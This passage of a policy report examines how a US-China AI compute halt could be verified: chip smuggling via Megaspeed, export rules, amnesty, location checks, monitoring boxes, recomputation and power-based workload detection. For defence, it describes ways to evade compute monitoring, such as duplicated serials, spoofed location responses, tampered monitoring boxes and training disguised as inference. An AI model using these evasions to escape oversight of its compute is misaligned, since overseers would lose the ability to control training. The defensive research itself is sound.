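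Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told American officials it sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays both findings. Neither finding shows that chips went on to China, but Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had already noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. The GB300s alone would need roughly 35 MW.

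Nvidia says its ban is still in force and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Stanciuc also reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having any Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia maintains that investigators "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims last year, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

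The case became a political scandal in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says three other departments had urged it to do so for months (Mollman, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denies a report that officials in his department thwarted investigators, who then took Nvidia cases to the FBI (International Business Times, *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department*, 2026). He is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December.

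The 50,000 chips matter to a verifier because a halt would rely on Nvidia's sales records to verify compliance, and those records were apparently far off for a customer under investigation. Nvidia also did not tell the US government that it had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, according to testimony by the company's lawyer (Zimmermann 2026, *Nvidia didn't tell US government it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list*). A halt agreement would have to require chip companies to report such decisions.

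### How many chips smugglers have moved

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) reports that experts estimated smuggling networks had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of blocked chips into China. It does not explain how they reached that estimate.

American prosecutions suggest a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled into China. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations with smuggling what the Department of Justice calls "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Two billion dollars would buy about 65,000 H100s at the 2025 price, or about 45,000 GB300s at the price in the Malaysian records. The real number could be lower, because charges are not convictions and the dollar total may include servers, chips that never arrived and chips bound for other countries.

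Seizures are much smaller. In one large case, Operation Gatekeeper, the Department of Justice reported seizing more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, the price of about 1,600 H100s. In another, four men allegedly shipped hundreds of chips through Malaysia and Thailand (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Anyone designing verification should probably plan for between 50,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips in China. Huawei's output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, is not much larger than the top of that range.

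### What the November 2026 rule covers

Until last month, American export law mostly did not cover rented computing. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home.

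An interim final rule changed this on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule, published as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two main licence requirements.

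Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to an overseas data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

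"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as one.

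Under the other requirement, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The main Gulf states are not among the five additions because older licence rules already cover them.

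As an export control, this closes much of the gap. As a check on a halt, it would leave a lot open:

- A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s without triggering the licence requirement. They would pass the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in four days and its general limit of 10^24 in less than six weeks.
- It could rent that many in each of several unconnected data centres, although using them together for one training run might count as linking them.
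- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt, and the chips that run them can also train models.
- The rule depends on control of American technology, so it would do little about a foreign data centre full of Huawei chips.
- American companies can train what they like abroad. Their suppliers report to Washington, and Beijing learns nothing.

A licence also doesn't tell anyone what the customer computes.

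### Amnesty for undeclared chips

Export-control officers want smuggled chips out of China, but inspectors verifying a halt would want the owners to declare them. Owners are unlikely to do so without an amnesty, because investigators could use each chip's serial number to trace it to whoever first bought it from Nvidia, and from there to the middlemen, who could go to prison.

Under the narrowest amnesty, Washington would not punish owners for possessing smuggled chips, and they could keep the chips and use them for anything the halt allows. But middlemen could still be prosecuted, and owners might hide chips to protect them. A full amnesty would cover everyone involved in the smuggling, which could mean dropping the current prosecutions and perhaps the Megaspeed investigation.

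As a compromise, Washington could promise not to use the declarations as evidence or as leads, but still prosecute anyone it caught by other means. American prosecutors already work this way with witnesses who testify under immunity, and must prove that their evidence came from elsewhere. China could not easily check whether Washington was keeping its promise. The promise would be more believable if a joint office held the list and did the matching, and export investigators never saw the list.

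The direct harm an amnesty would do to enforcement looks tolerable. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the twelve months to May, yet the smuggling continued. An amnesty that put 100,000 chips on the register would account for about sixty times as many chips as the value seized in Operation Gatekeeper could have bought.

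The harm to deterrence is more worrying, because anyone who expects an amnesty has a reason to smuggle more chips before it starts. The two governments could limit the amnesty to chips that reached China before a cutoff date that precedes the first public talks. Owners of chips that arrived later could still declare them without punishment but would have to put them in sealed storage. Some would hide them instead, so the cutoff would only reduce the problem.

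The president can pardon federal crimes and Commerce can waive civil penalties, so the main obstacle is Congress rather than the law. Members of both parties are now demanding to know why the government was so slow to act against one company, and they would be very hard to persuade to accept forgiving hundreds of smugglers. The trade still seems worth making as part of a real halt, since the chips are in China anyway, but without a halt it would only reward smuggling.

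Beijing would have to help, because some private owners will also want to hide chips from their own government. The amnesty should close on a fixed date, after which any undeclared chip breaches the agreement. An inspector who then finds an unlisted serial number would not have to argue about when or how the chip arrived.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it would catch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
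| Serial-number registers | Listed chips that turn up in the wrong place | Copied numbers |
| Customer identification by cloud companies | Large rentals by traceable customers | Front companies, or one job split among several providers |
| Joint audits of overseas data centres | Chips missing from the sites where owners say they are | Sites that the owner never mentions |
| Host states joining the halt | Data centres of any nationality on their territory | Countries that stay out and attract the business |

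A register is the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to cheat. In December 2024, after the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, Nvidia asked server makers to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. People involved in smuggling said they had evaded the checks, and some customers had duplicated serial numbers, according to Reuters' *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China*. Inspectors can catch duplicates by reading the numbers at every site on the same day, preferably from the chips rather than from labels. Location checks built into the chips would also help if both governments accepted them.

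Identifying customers has some precedent. A US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China requires the final recipient to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Under a halt, American cloud companies would have to do the same for Beijing's benefit. They already meter use for billing, so they could report customers by total FLOP rather than number of chips, which would prevent customers from avoiding reports by using fewer chips for longer. At $3 per chip-hour, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover anyone who spends about $21,000 or more, which is far too many ordinary customers. A threshold of 10^23 would raise that figure to about $210,000, which seems manageable.

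The Megaspeed case shows the limits of separate audits. The company says that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it over six months and found no violation, China Money Network reports, but the dispute continues a year later. In a joint audit, American, Chinese and local inspectors would count the chips in the same halls on the same day and sign one result. They should also compare each owner's purchases with the power its sites can supply, because a mismatch of this kind drew attention to Megaspeed.

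All of this requires the cooperation of the country where the data centre is located. Singapore helped the Americans inspect Megaspeed, but its own investigation concerns corporate fraud and false statements to suppliers. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier case in which Singapore also investigated possible fraud in server shipments. Singapore enforces its own laws and has no duty to enforce American export policy. If it joined a halt, its own laws would cover the halt's rules.

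Washington currently relies more on threats. The November rule warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions and tighter licensing. This may get Malaysia or Thailand to cooperate with American inspectors, but it won't persuade them that the inspections are neutral, and they would also have to admit Chinese inspectors. A 2024 American scheme offered a better exchange. Approved overseas data centres could get chips faster if they gave information about their customers and the host government promised to keep the technology secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

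A halt could build on that exchange. The host's officials would lead each inspection, Americans and Chinese could attend, and both would receive the findings at the same time. In return, the host would get a dependable supply of chips for permitted uses. The Gulf states would probably ask for more, because state-backed companies there develop their own models and a halt would stop that work too. If a country refused to join, the United States and China could together cut off its supply of advanced chips, which neither can do alone.

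The parties would also need a rule for assigning chips and customers to countries. The simplest is to count each chip once, in the country where it is located, and to assign each large customer to the country of its ultimate parent company. If a Chinese company rented chips in Johor, the chips would be on Malaysia's list and China would be responsible for the company's training runs.

### How many missing chips matter

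With those remedies in place, inspectors could compare what chip companies sold with what turned up. Here is an invented example for third countries.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold to buyers in third countries | 1,000,000 |
| Found in data centres there | 940,000 |
| In sealed stock or in transit | 20,000 |
| Verifiably destroyed | 10,000 |
| Declared in China under an amnesty | 20,000 |
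| Missing | 10,000 |

Without the amnesty, 30,000 chips would be missing. If 5,000 of the chips counted as found had duplicated serial numbers, 15,000 would actually be missing even with the amnesty.

Whether 10,000 is too many depends on the limit. One H100 does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of capacity, so a violator willing to wait a year needs this many:

| Limit in FLOP | Missing H100s that could reach it in a year |
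|---|---|
| 10^23 (post-training in the draft treaty) | 8 |
| 10^24 (all training in the draft treaty) | 80 |
| 10^25 | 800 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 |

With a limit of 10^27 operations, inspectors could lose track of 8 per cent of the million chips before the missing chips alone were enough to break the limit within a year. With a limit of 10^24, they could lose track of fewer than one in ten thousand, and no realistic count would be that accurate.

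The distribution of the missing chips therefore matters more than the total. If 10,000 chips are missing, the likely causes are breakage and poor records when 2,000 owners are short five each, but there may be a hidden data centre when one importer is short all of them. Inspectors should reconcile the numbers by owner and by shipment. A sensible rule might require any owner to explain a shortfall of more than 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, and require an immediate audit if the shortfall exceeds a few hundred. Under that rule, Nvidia and Megaspeed would have had to account for the 50,000 chips within days, whether or not any of them went to China.

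## Choosing monitoring hardware that neither government controls

Inspectors can use sales records and a chip register to work out how many chips each country should have. To learn where the chips are and what they are doing between visits, the two governments would need monitoring equipment. This could be an on-chip mechanism, built into the AI chips themselves, or separate devices attached to the cables and power supplies around them.

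### How a chip can show where it is

The best-developed on-chip mechanism is a location check. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150*t* km from the server.

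Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so a signal takes at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, and about 20 in optical fibre. A chip that responds within 5 milliseconds is less than 750 km away, so it can't be in Hainan.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because congestion and indirect cable routes can also delay replies from chips that are where they are declared to be. Each millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature also adds 150 km to the radius of the area where it could be. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites a former engineer, Tim Fist, who expects the method to show only which country a chip is in.

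That is often sufficient for export control, where the question is whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. To verify a halt, verifiers would need to know whether a chip in China is in a declared data centre or an undeclared one across town, and they probably can't determine that from timing alone. A cheat might also extract the key from a chip, leave a cheap device at the declared site to respond in its place, and use the chip elsewhere.

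Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. This shows that the method works on real chips, but not that it would withstand a state that owns the chips and can spend months attacking them.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious proposal. Engineers would put a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. This processor could enforce rules as well as report on compliance, for example by stopping a job that reaches an agreed number of FLOP or by refusing to link more than a set number of chips. The two governments could change the rules through a software update that needs both their signatures. But the design would take years to reach most data centres, and it would give whoever controlled the updates a great deal of power.

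### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require advanced American chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require a mechanism in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 also accepts periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, including location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, also shows that Commerce's deadline for imposing the basic requirement has slipped from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year in the committee's version. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. An amendment filed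 in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the one-year deadline.

The act is not yet law. In July the Senate included it and two other chip bills in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thinks Congress will probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, so the act could become law within weeks.

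Location checks on Nvidia chips look achievable, although the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

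### Why the same feature would fail in Beijing

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (July 2025 draft) would help enforce American law against China. It also has wider aims, and begins by declaring that American technology should be "the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence" in order to advance American foreign policy and national security. That declaration would do little to reassure a Chinese official who worried about backdoors during the H20 dispute.

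Supporters reply that the act contains no kill switch. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft prohibits features that could disable a chip "without due process" and leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, to a later study. But the due process would presumably be American. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan was also to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Beijing would be right to expect some members of Congress to ask for more once the first mechanism is in place.

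American critics also have security concerns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it. Clipper shows that a government can get such a design badly wrong, but a location check won't necessarily fail too, since it doesn't need access to anyone's messages.

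Publishing Nvidia's chip designs would not prove that the finished chips match them. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

The act is also too narrow to verify a halt. It covers chips that leave the United States, so Beijing would learn nothing about the far larger number in American data centres. It also doesn't cover Huawei's Ascend chips. If China built a similar mechanism into those, Washington would have to trust that mechanism's reports.

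### Devices outside the chip

External devices avoid much of this. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable, a power meter shows how hard the machines are working, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved them. A tap can read the light in an optical cable whether Nvidia or Huawei made the chips at either end. Each company uses some connections and data formats of its own, so a tap may need adapting, but that is far easier than redesigning a chip.

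Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and deploy external devices in as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a useful share of the world's chips. The shorter estimate is optimistic for a large system. They also identify many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of monitoring networks at scale.

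Current projects are small. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, describes two in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its own pilot has taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. At a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team attacks monitoring devices on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects use Nvidia hardware, so the claim that such devices work with any make of chip still needs to be tested on Huawei's.

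### Certification and authentication

Putting a foreign monitoring box in a data centre raises a problem that nuclear inspectors know well. The host needs assurance that the box reveals nothing beyond the agreed report (*certification*), and the inspector needs assurance that it works as designed and that nobody has altered it (*authentication*).

The host needs assurance that the monitoring device won't leak its secrets, and the inspectors need assurance that the device reports accurately. Measures that provide one assurance can easily destroy the other. If the inspectors bring the device from home, the host will fear a hidden radio, or a memory chip that leaves the country full of model weights. If the host supplies the device, the inspectors will fear that it reports ordinary customer traffic during a forbidden training run. Letting the host take the inspectors' device away for a week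 to search it for radios would also give the host time to tamper with it.

Neither side should be alone with a monitoring device that is going into service, and no device that has handled secret data should leave the host's site.

The first step is an open design, with every circuit diagram and every line of code available to both sides. Preferably, they also publish these so that outsiders can look for faults. Publishing them weakens security only slightly if the device depends on secret keys rather than a secret design. However, a good design doesn't prove that a particular device was built to match it.

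Checking for a match is much easier with old, simple components, because engineers can photograph the circuits under a microscope. For this reason, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a prototype for confirming nuclear warheads around the 6502, a 1975 processor with a few thousand transistors. A 6502 could not keep up with an AI cluster, where a single 400-gigabit cable carries 50 gigabytes a second. But designers can divide the job between an optical splitter, which diverts a little of the light from a cable, and the circuits that process that light. The splitter is essentially a piece of glass with no electronics to hide anything in, and only the processing circuits need to be fast.

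Those circuits still don't need a leading-edge plant, according to Harack and colleagues, so the two countries could make them together at an older plant where each can watch the other. Nobody yet knows how to do this at a leading-edge plant. Engineers from both sides would then assemble the boxes in the same room, ideally from ordinary parts bought from several distributors who don't know what the parts are for.

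### Picking boxes at random

A swapped component can still go unnoticed during joint assembly, so the two sides should order many more boxes than they need and take some apart. Suppose a data centre needs 100 boxes and the two governments order 200. After delivery, each government picks 50 at random and dismantles them in its own laboratory. The remaining 100 go into service.

If one government has secretly altered some of the boxes, the chance that the other's 50 include at least one of them is:

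| Altered boxes among the 200 | Chance that the other side picks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

With one altered box, the chance of catching it is 50 in 200. With ten, the chance of missing all of them is 150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 and so on for ten terms, or about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered box. If it recognises only half of the altered boxes it examines, the chance of catching a cheat who altered ten falls to about 75 per cent.

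Random selection therefore helps the inspector more than the host. To hide a large training run, a host would probably have to alter the boxes on many cables, and the inspector would almost certainly find an altered one. A spy might need only one leaking box, which would have a 75 per cent chance of going undetected.

The chance of finding a single altered box rises to 50 per cent if the governments draw all 100 boxes together and examine each one jointly. To keep the draw fair, each side could write down a secret number before either reveals its own. They would then add the two numbers and use the total to choose the boxes, so neither side could steer the result alone. At an illustrative $5,000 a box, 200 boxes cost $1 million, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025. Ordering more spares would raise the chance of detection further. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered box, the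 governments would have to order 2,000 and destroy 1,900, at a cost of $10 million.

Even that leaves some risk, so the host needs other protection against leaks. It can put the boxes in a room that blocks radio signals, filter their power supply and let the agreed report out through a single cable whose traffic it can read.

### Seals and two keys

Random selection checks the boxes only on the day of the draw. After that, tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened them. A seal might be a loop of optical fibre, or a patch of glitter in clear resin whose pattern is hard to copy. Skilled teams have defeated many commercial seals in tests, so each side should apply its own seal and photograph both.

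The monitoring boxes, spare parts and tools would stay in a room with two locks, and each government would hold the key to one. Staff from both governments would have to be present for repairs, so a diplomatic dispute could prevent them. If Beijing withdrew its staff over an American arms sale to Taiwan, as it suspended arms-control talks over such sales in 2024, a broken box at an American site could not be repaired. The agreement should set in advance how many boxes may fail before the chips they monitor have to stop.

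After installation, inspectors should also remove a few monitoring devices from service at random and dismantle them on the host's premises. The random checks discourage tampering after installation, and dismantling the devices on site keeps the secrets in them from leaving the building.

### Could the two countries develop this together?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged several kinds of AI safety research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms may be among the most suitable for cooperation. They also warned that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built infrastructure, the danger the random draw addresses.

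This conclusion rests on analysis and Cold War precedents. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped later arms-control talks. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, is a closer precedent because the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft.

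American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on safeguards technology in the 1990s, but the programme ended amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. Joint work on AI monitoring would be vulnerable to similar accusations. Engineers could reduce this risk by working on separate test equipment, away from real data centres and models, until the design is ready.

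### Export law

Engineers might need permission from both governments before starting work. US export controls cover some encryption software, and a monitoring box has to encrypt and sign its reports. Even explaining controlled technology to a Chinese colleague can count as an export. An American company would also need a licence to send controlled design files to SMIC, an obvious place to make simple chips in China, because SMIC is on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

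China may soon add obstacles of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the draft would cover a device that monitors a cluster.

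Open designs would help here as well. The Chinese draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and American rules exempt most published information. Neither exemption would necessarily cover a finished device or unpublished details of how to attack it. A halt agreement could include an annex listing the permitted equipment, and each government could issue a standing licence for everything on the list. Both governments would need a narrower version of that licence well before signing, so that their engineers could exchange prototypes and try to break them.

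## Checking what declared data centres compute

The more useful work the halt lets a declared data centre do, the harder it is for inspectors to establish what they need to with monitoring equipment. For each site, the two governments could choose among three rules: keep the machines switched off, run existing models only, or allow mixed work that includes small or narrow training runs within agreed limits.

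### Off, inference-only or mixed

To enforce the off rule, inspectors disconnect the power and network cables, seal the cabinets, put a meter on the supply and return periodically to check the seals. A hall of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 MW when running and almost nothing when off. If someone secretly restarted 100 chips, the meter would show an extra 140 kW. The inspectors would learn how many chips the site has and where they are, which the register already lists, and nothing about models, customers or software.

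In a hall that serves customers, the same 100 chips would add one per cent to a load that already changes with demand. An inference-only rule therefore needs evidence about the work itself. Inspectors have to establish that the chips are running models from an agreed list and aren't changing those models. They would probably also learn roughly how much the owner uses each model.

Data centres that mix permitted and prohibited work are the hardest to check. Training a model to read X-rays and training a more capable general model involve the same kinds of arithmetic, so inspectors may not be able to tell them apart from power readings and network traffic. They would need evidence about the training data, the code and the total FLOP, which AI companies guard closely.

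The off rule can't cover every chip, because a halt allows people to keep using existing models. The rule would suit the clusters that companies built to train the next models.

### From declaration to recomputation

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a monitoring scheme for sites that stay on, as a working draft for other specialists to criticise. The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash and any change to the file gives a different one, so a hash can be used to identify a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file's contents.

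1. **Declaration.** The operator lists the models it will run, each identified by its hash, and keeps a record of every job: the model, the chips, the time, the input and the output.
2. **Commitment.** The operator sends the inspectors a hash of each record and keeps the record itself. If it later alters the record, the hash will no longer match.
3. **Capture.** Network taps hash the traffic on the cables independently. If the operator leaves a message out of its records, the inspectors will hold a hash that no record explains.
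4. **Challenge.** The inspectors pick some of the records at random. They do this after the operator has committed to all of them, so it can't prepare honest records for the ones they will choose.
5. **Recomputation.** The operator puts the chosen records into a small group of trusted machines, which run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the results. The inspectors learn only whether they match, provided the machines keep the data secret.

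*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for the capture step. The gateway would sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, it would rewrite spare fields in each packet and even out the timing, because a cheat could use either to secretly send information out. The operator would receive a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it could confirm that they get only hashes. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

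The gateway stops the results of a secret job from leaving through the cables, but it does not directly stop the job. It also depends on guards and inspections to rule out other ways out, such as a hidden radio. Taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026).

Speed is another difficulty. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether an ordinary 32-core server could hash everything on a 400-gigabit link. The server kept up with large packets, and with 1,500-byte packets when it ran extra threads on each core. It fell behind with small packets, and such a link can carry nearly 600 million of them a second. The design would also need roughly one server per cable, and data centres are already installing links two and four times as fast.

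The operator has to store all the data that the taps hash. A fully used 400-gigabit cable carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, so it makes sense to put the taps at the boundary of the data centre, where there is less traffic than between the chips.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If one per cent are false, inspectors who check 300 records have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

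| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one if the same share of its records is false. But a violator at a huge site can hide the same forbidden run by falsifying a smaller share. At 40 per cent of capacity, 10,000 H100s do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.8 per cent of that, and inspectors would need roughly one check a day for a 95 per cent chance of catching it within the year. Post-training of 10^23 FLOP would use 0.08 per cent and need about ten checks a day for the same chance. Both estimates of the checks needed assume that each record covers the same amount of computing and that the trusted machines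 detect every false one.

With these numbers, the inspectors have the advantage because, as Cankaya points out, a government has to pass every check to keep its cheating secret. They lose that advantage if the government can dismiss a failed check as a malfunction. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to find the common causes of false alarms in advance and agree on a series of steps for investigating the rest. A sensible first step would be to recompute the failed record on a second machine.

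### Why honest machines disagree

Recomputation is complicated because two chips often give different results for the same calculation. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and it gets 1,000 again when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can depend on how many other customers' requests they are processing.

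The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change what a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one it chooses. Everything after that token may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

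The method deals with this in two ways. First, the trusted machine reads the recorded answer instead of writing its own. At each position, it works out which token it would have chosen given the recorded text before it, so an early difference can't spoil the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than writing an answer, because the machine can process all the positions together. Second, the operator and the inspectors agree on the seed that generates the model's random choices, so both machines make the same ones.

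With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method scores how far each recorded token falls short of the trusted machine's choice and compares the average with scores from honest runs. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy with weights compressed to four bits each.

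The test results were less clear when the operator and the verifier used different Nvidia chips, because the differences that appear even when the operator is honest grew and hid the smallest changes. Results might be even less clear when comparing Nvidia and Huawei chips. Inspectors could avoid the problem by rerunning each job on the same type of chip that first ran it, but in China they would then be relying on Huawei hardware.

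DiFR also checks inference only. For mixed work, the trusted machines would have to re-run part of a training job, starting from one saved version of the model and checking that they reach the next. Baker and colleagues say that detecting data and code designed to pass a partial re-run is an unsolved problem. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers a possible shortcut for sites that do no frontier training. It argues that ordinary inference has a checkable property that a frontier training run cannot have, even with specially designed algorithms.

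More basically, recomputation can only check work that appears in the records. If a chip trains a model while the records show it as idle, and it sends out no data, inspectors have no record of the training to select. The remaining methods are mainly useful for closing this gap.

### Reading the power supply

During training, a chip repeatedly runs the model to make predictions, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. Inference involves only the predictions. The update stands out in the chip's power draw because the chip spends that time mostly moving data to and from memory.

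Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after showing it the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three cases. In the fourth, which spread light training thinly through ordinary inference, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a violator who used them would need more chips or more time.

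Chips also have built-in power sensors, which are cheaper to use but less trustworthy, because the operator's software reports the readings and could replay old ones while the chip did something else. Using built-in sensors, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training with 98 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 43 per cent for training disguised in the way that was hardest to detect.

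Both studies needed examples of training to learn from, but the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

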